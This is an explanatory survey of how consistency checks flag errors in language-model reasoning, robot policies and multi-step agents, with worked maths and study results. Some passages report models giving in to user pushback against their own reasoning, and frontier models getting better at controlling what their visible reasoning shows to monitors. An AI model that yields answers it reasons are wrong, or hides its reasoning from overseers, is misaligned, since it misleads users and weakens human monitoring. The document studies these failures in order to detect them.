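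In a related check, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each chain of thought three-quarters of the way through and had the model finish it again (*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*). On olympiad science problems, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B reached the same answer again 66% of the time when the first answer was right and 22% when it was wrong. On AIME 2025, the figures were 96% and 62%. If right and wrong first answers were equally common, an answer that reappeared would be right 75% of the time on the science problems and 61% on AIME.

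Across 20 model-benchmark pairs, this check had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.80 and beat the other scores in 15. These values measure how well the check separates right from wrong chains for the same problem. Most of the earlier AUROC figures compare different questions, so a score could also do well there by separating hard questions from easy ones.

### A test for too much wavering

A system has to change its mind to learn, so an agent needs some idea of how much change is reasonable. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin derived a standard. Suppose a system gives a claim probability p and revises it several times. Its uncertainty at each point is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and zero when the system is certain. Its movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. If the system is Bayesian, meaning it revises its beliefs by the rules of probability, its expected movement equals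 the expected fall in its uncertainty.

The proof uses the fact that a Bayesian can't predict the direction of the next revision, since anyone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. If the current belief is p and the next is q, the expected value of q is therefore p, and the expected squared change, E[(q − p)²], simplifies to E[q²] − p². The expected fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)], also simplifies to E[q²] − p². Adding up the steps shows that the two totals are equal over a whole sequence.

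If a belief goes from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and then 0.9, the squared changes are 0.09, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.25, for a total movement of 0.82. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.09, a reduction of 0.16. The belief moves about five times as much as that reduction would justify on average.

This one sequence still proves nothing, because the rule is about averages and a perfect Bayesian can be unlucky. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives a claim a 90% chance and then learns the truth. Uncertainty falls by 0.09 either way, but the movement is 0.01 if the claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and 0.81 if it is false. The average movement is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, as the rule requires, yet anyone who saw only the unlucky case would think the forecaster had wildly overreacted.

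The test needs many sequences because it compares averages. If average movement exceeds the average fall in uncertainty by more than chance would explain, the model wavers too much. A developer can run the test without knowing the right answers. But a model that gives a false claim a 99% chance of being true from beginning to end will pass, because neither its estimate nor its uncertainty changes.

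The claim also has to stay the same throughout. An agent's belief that "the patient is allergic to penicillin" should change when a tool returns a test result, but the claim itself stays the same, whereas "the current answer is right" becomes a different claim if the answer changes. Zhou and colleagues similarly distinguish the chance that a model's answer would be right if it stopped now from the chance that its final answer will be right. An exact forecast of the final outcome has to obey the Bayesian rule, but the quality of the current answer can rise or fall predictably.

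The answer a model gives when forced to answer partway through its reasoning can differ sharply from the one it reaches if allowed to continue. At 90 points where a model's forced answer was right, Zhou and colleagues inserted into its reasoning a sentence that claimed to have found an error and gave a wrong answer. Forced answers immediately afterward were right only 32% of the time. When the model was free to continue, it ended up right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the false correction. An agent watching the forced answers would have seen an alarming change, but the best response would have been to let the model keep reasoning.

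*Martingale Score* (2025) applies a closely related test to language models. It measures a model's belief before and after extended reasoning or new evidence, then fits a line that uses the starting belief to predict the change. For a Bayesian, the slope is zero. If every claim that starts at 0.8 rises to 0.86 and every claim that starts at 0.2 falls to 0.14, the changes differ by 0.12 over a range of 0.6, so the slope is 0.2. A positive slope indicates entrenchment, meaning the model predictably becomes more certain of what it first believed.

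In this example, the movement is 0.0036 and the fall in uncertainty is 0.0396, so the entrenched model moves far too little for the certainty it gains. A model that wavers too much would tend to have a negative slope, because its high beliefs would fall back and its low ones would rise again. Agent developers should probably check for both faults, since entrenchment makes a model look reassuringly stable.

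### Pushback and doubt

In a conversation, an answer can also change because the user objects to it. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged models eight times in a row with expressions of doubt, appeals to experts and wrong suggestions, but no new evidence. They then checked whether each model's reasoning supported its answer. For example, Qwen3-32B first correctly answered C to a question about where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. After a single "Are you sure?", it again concluded in its reasoning that the answer was C, but it responded with D.

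Qwen3-32B switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 12.0% of general-knowledge questions with its reasoning mode on, and on 30.1% with it off. When the model first gave a wrong answer with reasoning mode on, its reasoning still reached the right conclusion 50.7% of the time. With reasoning mode off, the text before its wrong answer supported the right conclusion 12.8% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between what a model works out and what it answers.

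Reasoning seems to have a larger effect in preventing ordinary cases where the model gives in. Multiplying the rates shows that flips against sound reasoning rose from about 4% of questions to 6%, while all other flips fell from about 26% to 6%.

When a new answer contradicts the reasoning before it, pressure from the user is a likely cause, and an agent shouldn't act on the answer. Replacing the answer with the reasoning's conclusion isn't a reliable fix. It did more harm than good when Li and colleagues tried it on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They think this happened because reasoning written under pressure also contains the wrong option the user suggested.

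If the reasoning changed along with the answer, the agent could ask the original question several more times in fresh conversations that leave out the objection. If nearly all the fresh answers match the original one, the objection probably caused the change. If they are split, the model was already unsure and the objection only swayed it, so the agent should treat the case as real doubt. If the user gave evidence as well as insisting, the fresh conversations should include the evidence but not the insistence, for the same reason that *BeliefScope* varies the two separately.

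Fresh conversations also have the advantage of not depending on readable reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A model that works out its answer before writing anything can give the same forced answer throughout, whether or not that answer is right.

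## Perceptions and planned movements that change from moment to moment

The software in a self-driving car or robot processes many camera images a second and produces new labels, positions and plans from them. It takes little computation for a monitor to compare each output with the previous one. But a label may change because a cyclist has come out from behind a van, so the monitor has to pick out the changes that aren't caused by changes in the scene.

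### Impossible changes

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes short programs, called model assertions, that check for such changes. In its video example, a detector draws a box around each vehicle in each frame, and a linking step gives the boxes of one vehicle the same identity number across frames. The assertion raises a flicker alarm if a vehicle disappears and returns, or appears and disappears, within a time limit the developer sets, such as one second. For heart recordings, an assertion raises an alarm if the diagnosis switches from one rhythm to another and back within 30 seconds, because medical guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose atrial fibrillation.

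A limit on plausible speed can use the same linked boxes. If an object labeled as a pedestrian moves 3 meters between frames a tenth of a second apart, its speed is 30 meters per second, or 67 mph. The label, one of the positions or the link between the boxes must be wrong, though the rule doesn't show which. The same movement would be normal for a car on a highway.

Kang and colleagues checked 50 random alarms from each rule by hand. The vehicle detector was wrong in 96% of the alarms for a vehicle that vanished and returned, and in 88% of those for a vehicle that appeared briefly. The remaining alarms came from mistakes in the linking step. A rule that compared a camera with a laser scanner was right in 98% of its alarms. The rules also found errors in boxes that the detector had scored with higher confidence than about 94% of its boxes. A confidence threshold would have missed these errors.

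These figures leave out errors that trigger no alarm. If a detector misses a parked truck in every frame, or labels it a bridge in every frame, its output never flickers. The rules also need frequent images. One of the driving datasets had only two frames per second, too few for the flicker rule.

In recorded video, the rules can help repair errors as well as find them. When a car was missing from one frame, Kang and colleagues filled in its box using the surrounding frames. Retraining the detector on 1,000 frames, three-quarters of which had triggered the flicker rule, raised its score on a standard accuracy measure from 34.4 to 49.9. Software in a moving car doesn't have later frames to check, so when an object vanishes, it can't distinguish a flicker from a real departure until the object returns or enough time has passed.

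### What it costs to wait for a steady label

The usual remedy for flicker is to act on a label only after it has lasted for a while. At 45 mph, a car travels about 20 meters during a one-second wait to confirm a label. Uber's test car had a one-second delay before emergency braking.

A car at that speed needs about 29 meters to stop if it brakes hard, slowing by 7 meters per second every second. If an obstacle is 29 meters away and the car spends one second confirming it is there, only 9 meters remain for braking, and the car hits the obstacle at about 38 mph.

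A hold-for-k filter, like the one for reasoning chains, has the further drawback here of responding most slowly when the label is least steady. The table is based on ten frames per second, a filter that requires three detections in a row, and errors that are independent between frames.

| Share of frames in which the detector finds the object | Average frames until three in a row | Distance covered at 45 mph |
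|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 6 m |
| 80% | 4.8 | 10 m |
| 50% | 14 | 28 m |
| 30% | 51 | 104 m |

An object that the detector finds in only half the frames may still be a person crossing the road. A filter tuned on clear objects would react to that person more than 20 meters later than to a clear one.

Waiting also helps less than it seems to, because errors in successive frames aren't independent. Frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, so a reflection that causes one false report will probably cause the next. If a detector reports an object that isn't there in 2% of frames, the chance of three false reports in a row is therefore probably higher than the eight in a million that independent errors would give. Successive forced answers from one chain of reasoning aren't independent either.

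A filter could accept a new obstacle after one or two frames but require a much longer run of empty frames before dropping it. Most of its mistakes would then cause unnecessary braking, which has its own dangers in traffic but gives the car more room.

### Comparing successive plans for the same moments

Planned movements can be unstable too. A robot policy is a model that turns camera images and other sensor readings into movements. Many current policies predict a sequence of future movements, carry out the first part and then predict again. If a policy predicts 16 steps and carries out eight, its first prediction covers steps 0 to 15 and its next covers steps 8 to 23. Both include steps 8 to 15, so a monitor can compare the two plans for those steps.

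Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a monitor called STAC on this overlap. They used diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them into a movement, so repeated sampling gives different movements. At each prediction, STAC samples a batch of 32 to 256 movement sequences. Call the batch from the earlier prediction P and the batch from the later one Q, both cut to the shared steps. One of the distances they tested is

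D(P, Q) = E[κ(a, a′)] + E[κ(b, b′)] − 2E[κ(a, b)],

where a and a′ come from P, b and b′ come from Q, and E is the average over pairs. The similarity κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/β) is 1 for identical movements and close to 0 for very different ones, and β sets how quickly it falls. The distance is zero if the two batches have the same distribution. STAC adds up the distances over the run,

η = D(P₀, Q₁) + D(P₁, Q₂) + D(P₂, Q₃) + …,

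and raises an alarm when the total η passes a threshold γ.

Comparing whole distributions matters when there is more than one good plan. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. For simplicity, let κ be 1 for two movements on the same side and 0 for two movements on opposite sides.

| Earlier prediction (left / right) | Later prediction (left / right) | Distance |
|---|---|---|
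| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 100% / 0% | 0.5 |
| 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 2 |
| 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0 |

The distance is zero while the robot could still take either route. If the monitor compared only one sampled movement from each prediction, the two samples would take opposite routes half the time, and a free choice would look like confusion. Committing to one side adds 0.5, but this also happens in successful runs, so the threshold can allow for it. Each complete reversal adds 2, so repeated reversals soon push the total past the threshold. The bottom row would be the same even if the left-hand route led into a wall.

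### The bound on false alarms

Agia and colleagues set γ using only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task. They placed it at about the 95th percentile of the runs' final totals. They prove that a new successful run from the same conditions has at most a δ chance, here 5%, of triggering an alarm at any point.

For the proof, it is enough to consider final totals, because distances are never negative. The running total therefore never falls, and if it passes γ at any moment, the final total is also above γ. The new run and the 50 earlier ones come from the same conditions, so the new total is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 51. If γ is the 49th smallest of the 50 earlier totals, the new total exceeds it only by ranking 50th or 51st, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%.

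By the same argument, a few calibration runs give only a weak guarantee. For a test with a real robot, the researchers had ten successful runs to calibrate on. A new successful run's total exceeds all ten with probability 1/11, so even a threshold set at the highest of them cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 9%.

The proof doesn't cover failures, so the monitor may miss any proportion of them. It also doesn't cover successes under unfamiliar conditions. Agia and colleagues removed simulated runs in which the robot succeeded in an unacceptable way, such as with a lot of jitter. Those runs would have raised the threshold and made STAC less sensitive, but without them the bound covers only acceptable successes.

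### When a robot fails steadily

STAC did very well on erratic failures in a simulated task called Close Box, in which two robot arms had to fold down the lids of a box whose size sometimes differed from the training examples. It caught 99% of the failures, passed 94% of the successes and had an overall accuracy of 96%. Measuring how much the sampled movements varied at a single moment caught only 26% of the failures. Monitors that compared camera images with those from earlier successes flagged every run with an unfamiliar box, although the robot succeeded in 41% of those runs.

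It did much worse when the robot carried out a bad plan consistently, for example by laying a blanket in the wrong place. In two tasks where most failures were of this kind, it caught 44% of the failures. Agia and colleagues therefore paired it with a vision-language model, which judged from a video of the run, a description of the task and the time limit whether the robot was making progress. The combination, called Sentinel, raises an alarm if either part does, and it caught 93% of the failures in the same two tasks.

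| Task and main kind of failure | Caught by STAC | Caught by video model | Caught by both together | False alarms, both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box, erratic | 99% | 77% | 100% | 13% |
| Close Box, steady | 65% | 88% | 96% | 14% |
| Cover Object, steady | 12% | 85% | 88% | 11% |
| Push Chair, real robot | 80% | 90% | 100% | 10% |

The pooled 44% combines very different results from the two tasks. On Cover Object, the blanket task, the robot's plans changed so little that STAC was nearly useless. The real-robot test had only ten failures and ten successes, so each failure accounts for ten percentage points.

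The video models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is tolerable for a robot that has stalled but not for one about to knock something over. It also needed the whole video, because from a single image it couldn't detect whether the lids had moved, and it classified every Close Box run as a failure.

Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, presents the monitor as one of several mechanisms that operate around a trained policy. Others trace the policy's failures to particular training demonstrations or estimate whether a sequence of skills will succeed. The chapter on monitoring keeps the 2024 results and describes their limits. Guaranteeing that the monitor will detect failures would require recordings of failed runs, and some failures may involve neither erratic behavior nor a visible lack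 of progress. STAC detects failures as they happen and isn't designed to predict them.

### Requiring two warning signs

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested FIPER, which aims to predict failures, against STAC and three other monitors. They object that STAC tends to treat a robot's choice between routes as uncertainty, as with the 0.5 in the table of distances. FIPER instead measures how scattered the planned movements are at one moment. It samples a batch of them, sorts the planned positions into bins and computes their entropy.

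Variance would be misleading here because it can be lower when the robot is more uncertain. Suppose half the samples pass an obstacle 1 meter to the left and half pass it 1 meter to the right. The variance is 1, but the positions fill only two bins, so the entropy is 0.69 nats. If the samples are spread evenly over ten bins across the middle meter, where the obstacle is, the variance is only 0.08, but the entropy is 2.30 nats.

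FIPER's other warning sign is an unfamiliar image. It uses two small neural networks, one with fixed random settings and one that learns to imitate the first one's output on images from successful runs. Their outputs nearly match on familiar images and differ more on unfamiliar ones. FIPER adds up this difference and the score for scattered plans, each over a short window of recent steps. It raises an alarm only if both totals are too high, because a robot can often cope with an unfamiliar image, and briefly scattered plans may be harmless.

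Over five tasks, FIPER had an average balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for STAC. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm, so random guessing scores about 0.5. FIPER's correct alarms also came earlier, after an average of 30% of the maximum run length, compared with 42% for STAC.

By requiring both signs before raising an alarm, FIPER caught 91% of failures and passed 65% of successes. With the same thresholds, raising an alarm when either sign appeared caught every failure but passed only 5% of successes, so the robot would have stopped almost every time.

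Even the better version interrupted about a third of successful runs. Römer and colleagues prove a bound on false alarms similar to the one for STAC, but it doesn't apply to the type of threshold used for these results. With a threshold covered by the proof, FIPER raised no alarm on 84% of successful runs and caught 72% of failures.

They also noticed a problem with running totals like STAC's. Failed runs usually last longer than successful ones, because a robot stops once it succeeds but otherwise keeps trying. A total that can only grow will be higher after a long run, even if the robot's plans are no more erratic.

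### Failure detectors against a clock

In *EgoOddball* (November 2026), Li, Fan and colleagues measured how well run length alone works as a monitor. They replaced each monitor's score with the number of elapsed steps and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. The resulting clock uses no camera or other sensor. It learns how long successful runs last and raises an alarm when a new run takes longer than nearly all of them.

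The real-robot chair runs from Agia and colleagues show why this works. All ten successes ended by step 24, and all ten failures lasted at least 40 steps. A clock calibrated on earlier successes raised its alarm at step 24, catching every failure and wrongly flagging two successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.90.

The run lengths determine the best balanced accuracy any such clock could reach. A clock that goes off at a given step passes the successes that have ended by then and catches the failures that are still running. If S and F are the shares of successes and failures that have ended by that step, its balanced accuracy is ½(1 + S − F). The ceiling is the highest such value at any step, and it was at least 0.76 in 21 of 25 released sets of robot runs.

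Li and colleagues reran FIPER on its own five tasks. They also compared it with the clock at a fixed point, a quarter of the way through the longest run, using only runs still in progress. By then, all of these runs have lasted equally long, so the clock scores exactly 0.5.

| Task | FIPER, whole run | Clock, whole run | FIPER, quarter point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.547 |
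| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.533 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.669 |
| PushChair | 0.969 | 1.000 | too few runs |

On PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, the clock scored 0.971 and FIPER scored 0.712. Both caught nearly all the failures, but the clock passed 94% of successful runs and FIPER only 44%. The clock scored higher because it raised fewer false alarms, so its lead isn't evidence that FIPER merely flags long runs.

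The audit also covered STAC, using the scores that Agia and colleagues released for the real chair task and ten versions of PushT. Under Sentinel's own alarm rule, the clock's balanced accuracy was between 0.89 and 1.00, and no version of STAC or the video model was reliably better on any set. On the chair task, STAC's versions scored 0.75 to 0.85 and GPT-4o scored 0.95, but with only 20 runs, GPT-4o's lead over the clock could easily be due to chance. At the quarter point on PushT, STAC scored between 0.49 and 0.63. Agia and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy above 90% on PushT, but that now looks like weak evidence that unstable plans give an early warning. The audit didn't cover the Close Box runs behind the 96% figure.

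A third group of scores came from SAFE, a failure detector for robot models that take instructions in words. Li and colleagues tested only its simple measures of token uncertainty, not its trained detectors. In one set of simulated runs, the improbability of the least likely token had an AUROC of 0.88 over whole runs, but 0.63 when each run was cut to the length of the shortest run on its task. SAFE's own evaluation makes this cut, and the audit's results support doing so. In one set of real-robot runs that all lasted 50 steps, the token measures scored between 0.45 and 0.54, about as good as guessing. Li and colleagues didn't score newer detectors such as *ActProbe* (2026), which reads the movements a robot model plans.

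FIPER did better on a measure that Römer and colleagues had themselves introduced to reward early alarms. Each caught failure scores one point minus the fraction of the maximum run length that has passed when the alarm is raised, so a late alarm scores little. The clock never scored significantly higher than FIPER on this measure, and it scored clearly lower on Stacking and Pretzel. At the quarter point, FIPER was also better than chance on Sorting and Stacking, though it was not better than chance on PushT at any point tested. Some of FIPER's reported performance came from choosing its settings on the test runs. When Li and colleagues chose the settings on half the runs and tested on the other half, its time-weighted score fell by 0.04 on average.

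Most of these comparisons are exploratory, and two of the FIPER tasks had only 20 test runs. The evidence for the effect of run length is stronger, because Li and colleagues planned a separate test of it in advance. They recorded 816 new runs with a fixed robot model, GR00T N1.7, and changed only the rule for ending a run. The clock scored 0.500 when every run had the same length and 0.965 when runs stopped at success.

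A clock can still be a useful safeguard, since a robot that has taken longer than almost every successful run probably needs help. It takes almost no computation, but it can't warn of a failure until most successful runs would have finished. A monitor that compares plans or images takes more computation, so it has to detect failures before then to be worth using. In another planned test, with 1,248 runs of equal length, adding camera images to a monitor that already had the robot's positions and actions raised AUROC by 0.0035, well below the 0.02 the researchers had set as a useful gain. The actions may already reflect much of what the camera recorded, since the policy chose them from the same images.

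## Repeated runs of agents that take many steps

The robot monitors compare plans within a single run. With a software agent, such as one that searches documents or edits code, a developer can also run the whole task several times and compare the trajectories, which are the full sequences of observations, reasoning steps and actions from each run.

In the invented example below, an agent checks three times whether the lease on a company's Oslo office ends this year.

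| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search "Oslo lease" | Search "Oslo lease" | Search "office leases" |
| 2 | Open the contract | Open the contract | Open a spreadsheet |
| 3 | Answer yes | Open an amendment | Answer yes |
| 4 | – | Answer no | – |

The agreement score for the final answers is 67%, but the action sequences are all different, which suggests more doubt than the score alone. Runs 1 and 3 first diverge at step 1, and runs 1 and 2 at step 3. The later divergence matters more here, because only run 2 found the amendment. If the amendment extended the lease, the majority answer is wrong.

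A developer can safely repeat whole runs only if the runs have no lasting effects. If a customer-service agent issues a refund in run 1, in run 2 it will either pay the customer again or find the refund on record and stop. If it stops, the runs will seem to disagree, but this isn't instability, because the first run changed the records. Lin and colleagues make the same point about runs that send messages or delete files. Running the agent on a copy of the environment helps, but the copy won't include the real customers who would read the agent's messages.

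The alternative to repeating whole runs is to pause before each action, sample several proposals for it and execute at most one. Sampling proposals doesn't execute them, so this works even for dangerous actions. But it checks only one step at a time, and taking five samples at each of 50 steps requires 250 generations.

### Disagreement across 8,000 runs

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions, 8,000 runs in total. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant. The agent could search for titles, retrieve a text or finish with an answer, and it took four or five steps on average. These tools only read from a fixed collection, so no run could affect another.

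| Model | Average number of distinct action sequences | Accuracy with one or two sequences | Accuracy with four or more | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 86% | 60% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 86% | 53% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 87% | 41% | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 82% | 65% | 0.71 |

The AUROC values show how well disagreement predicts that a model's most common answer is wrong. Each value uses the measure that worked best for that model, which was the number of action sequences for Gemini and the entropy of the final answers for the other three. Choosing the measure on the same questions slightly inflates the values. Still, on a subset of 100 questions and three models, disagreement predicted errors better (AUROC 0.65 to 0.74) than the confidence the models stated after each run (0.48 to 0.55).

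Difficulty could explain much of this, since hard questions tend to cause both errors and disagreement. Mehta sorted the questions by the average accuracy of all four models. On the 132 easy questions, three models were 7 to 17 percentage points more accurate where they behaved consistently, while Claude was right over 90% of the time either way. On the 36 hardest questions, three models were slightly less accurate where they behaved consistently. This reversal came partly from strict scoring, which marked "Pasek and Paul" wrong because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul", and it disappeared under a more lenient score. After statistically controlling for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy was clear for Gemini, weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and absent for Claude.

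Disagreement between runs can be a useful warning even if it only reflects how hard a question is, because that difficulty isn't known in advance. It would be less useful for an agent whose tasks are all similarly hard.

Mehta also ran the four models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software issues that agents try to fix. The models ranked in the same order as before by how much their number of steps varied between runs. This suggests that some models are consistently more variable than others, but the full set of coding tasks had no correctness results, so it doesn't show whether the variation predicts errors in code.

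### Voting and filtering

A developer can use repeated runs to choose the most common answer, or to decide whether to answer. The second use worked much better for three of the four models.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Majority of three runs | Accuracy when all three agree | Share of questions on which all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
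| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting raised accuracy by at most two points, far less than it had raised PaLM's accuracy on school arithmetic. Mehta attributes this to early mistakes, such as searching for the wrong person, that make the rest of a run go wrong in the same way each time. Between 5.5% (Llama) and 10% (Claude) of tasks were stable errors, meaning that the model used at most two action sequences and its most common answer was wrong. Such tasks made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's, which may be why Llama gained the most from voting.

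Answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, but left roughly two in five questions unanswered. It barely helped Gemini, apparently because Gemini's three runs agreed on a wrong answer for about 17% of questions (26.6% of 64.7%), compared with about 7% for each of the other models. Only 9% of Gemini's tasks were stable errors when stability was measured by the count of action sequences, so Gemini must often have reached the same wrong answer through different sequences of actions.

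Counting distinct action sequences would therefore have been a better filter for Gemini. Over ten runs, it used one or two sequences on 61% of the questions and was right on 87% of those. To find out which comparison suits a model, a developer would need some tasks with known answers.

### Why warnings come late

Ideally, an agent would detect a failing run before it has spent much time or done any damage. Early disagreement between runs is only a weak sign of failure. When Mehta used agreement on the second action to predict whether the majority answer would be right, the AUROC was 0.60 for Claude, 0.58 for Gemini, 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.49 for Llama. Two runs can begin with different searches that are both good.

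The evidence on Llama is a little mixed. Its runs had diverged by step 2 on half of the tasks, and it was right on 72% of those and 86% of the rest. That difference alone would give an AUROC of about 0.6. The lower AUROC comes from a smaller set of 100 questions and a finer measure of agreement.

Longer runs don't seem to solve the problem. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on three sets of difficult research questions. The agents could search the web and read pages, with a limit of 80 tool calls. At every step, they output a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the researchers computed several uncertainty scores from the token probabilities. The researchers ran each model eight times per question and measured how well each score, taken at different points in the run, predicted the outcome, averaging over the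 15 pairings of model and question set.

At the end of a run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no score averaged more than 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, all were below 0.70. Combining the scores with a trained classifier didn't help. The halfway figures may also be hard to use in practice, since the length of a run isn't known in advance.

The halfway confidence was also far too high, averaging 77% when only 31% of the runs succeeded. A rule that flagged every run with confidence below 90% would have caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs failed, compared with 62% of all runs. The same rule applied to confidence at the end of the runs would have caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs failed.

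Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement mainly to path switching, in which an agent gives up one line of search and starts another. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried four searches with different combinations of clues, but these figures applied to searches that it soon abandoned. It then found Francis L. Bartels, the right answer, and its confidence rose to 95%.

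The researchers searched for phrases such as "try a different approach" and detected at least one switch of approach in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. In the five steps before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 for every pairing. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. But steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, so switching may not be the only cause of the increase. On Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers detected switches in only 37% of runs, yet confidence also tracked correctness better late in runs.

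Final confidence worked surprisingly well, given that Mehta found stated confidence nearly useless, but the models, tasks and ways of asking all differed. Perhaps an agent that fails at a hard web search often reports low confidence because it hasn't found an answer, while a wrong answer to a HotpotQA question looks complete. Comparing the answers of eight finished runs was usually slightly less effective than final confidence on the web-search questions, but one version of semantic entropy did better on Humanity's Last Exam.

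### Early actions that cannot be undone

For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low. In their tests, they told the restarted agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. With two models and three question sets, this method gave higher accuracy for the same number of steps than making the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence dropped during a run.

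Restarting works because abandoning a web search does no harm. If an agent emails a client at step 5 and loses confidence at step 40, the warning comes too late to stop the email. An agent that can choose the order of its work should therefore do the reading first and leave irreversible actions until its answer has settled, so that it can check its confidence before taking them.

This isn't always possible, since some tasks require changes along the way. Li and colleagues tested three models on 89 command-line tasks from TerminalBench 2.0, where an agent may create files or alter a system. Halfway through a run, stated confidence predicted success with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78, clearly better than in web research. The agents also switched paths less often, perhaps because earlier changes limited what they could do next. These results are encouraging, but with an AUROC in this range,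 any confidence cutoff would still miss many bad runs or stop many good ones. Stated confidence also predicts whether the whole task will succeed, which can differ from whether the next command is safe.

Lin and colleagues located the first error in runs of ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it away. They counted a step as an error if it lengthened the shortest remaining route to the goal, as calculated by a planning program. Among runs with an error, the first came about 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama 3.1 8B. Each model's average confidence in the action that caused the error was about 85%.

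In about 60% of those runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error. Yet only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent repairing the damage, since each run was limited to 50 steps. An early error can therefore cause a run to fail even when the agent can undo it, and a low-confidence alarm would probably have missed many of these errors.

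### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated run

Lin and colleagues show with a simple example that multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong estimate of a run's chance of success, even if every step's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a task has two steps, both of which must succeed, and the agent correctly gives each a 50% chance. Multiplying gives 25%. But if both steps need heads on the same coin toss, the run succeeds 50% of the time. If step 1 needs heads and step 2 needs tails on that toss, the run never succeeds.

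The key factor is whether the failures tend to happen in the same runs. The table extends the example to steps that each succeed 90% of the time.

| Relationship between failures | Both of two steps succeed | All of ten steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No two failures occur in the same run | 80% | 0% |
| Failures are independent | 81% | 35% |
| All failures occur in the same runs | 90% | 90% |

When a run has two fairly reliable steps, multiplying their success rates always gives a close estimate of how often the whole run succeeds. But calibrated confidence of 90% in each of ten steps is compatible with any success rate from 0% to 90% for the whole run, and the steps' individual success rates can't narrow that range.

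Failures did tend to cluster in the same runs in ALFWorld. For Qwen3.5-9B, the product of the actual success rates of the first 20 steps was 49%, but 62% of runs completed those steps without an error. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. These products use measured success rates, but an agent's stated confidence may also be wrong at each step, and multiplying can increase the error. When Lin and colleagues chained four quiz questions, the average calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains.

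The product of the steps' success rates also counts a run as failed if any step fails. An agent that retries a failed search may still complete its task, so a developer needs to measure success over whole runs.

### Stated confidence against a count of steps

Lin and colleagues therefore asked agents at each step for the probability that the whole task would succeed. They compared the answers with a formula that uses only the number of steps taken so far, like the clock for robot runs. The table gives results for three open models. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual success rate.

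| Task and model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step count | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

On HotpotQA, the differences were small enough to be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. On ALFWorld, counting steps was clearly better. Successful runs there tend to finish early, as they did in the robot tests. The step count had an advantage in calibration because the researchers fitted its formula to earlier runs. When they adjusted the stated confidence in the same way, it became about as well calibrated, but it still ranked runs worse than the step count did.

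The comparison favors the counter because it pools predictions from different steps. At any single step, the counter would score exactly 0.5, as the robot clock did. Llama's 0.29 may also come partly from confidence that stayed high or rose in runs that were making no progress, rather than from confusing good and bad runs at the same step.

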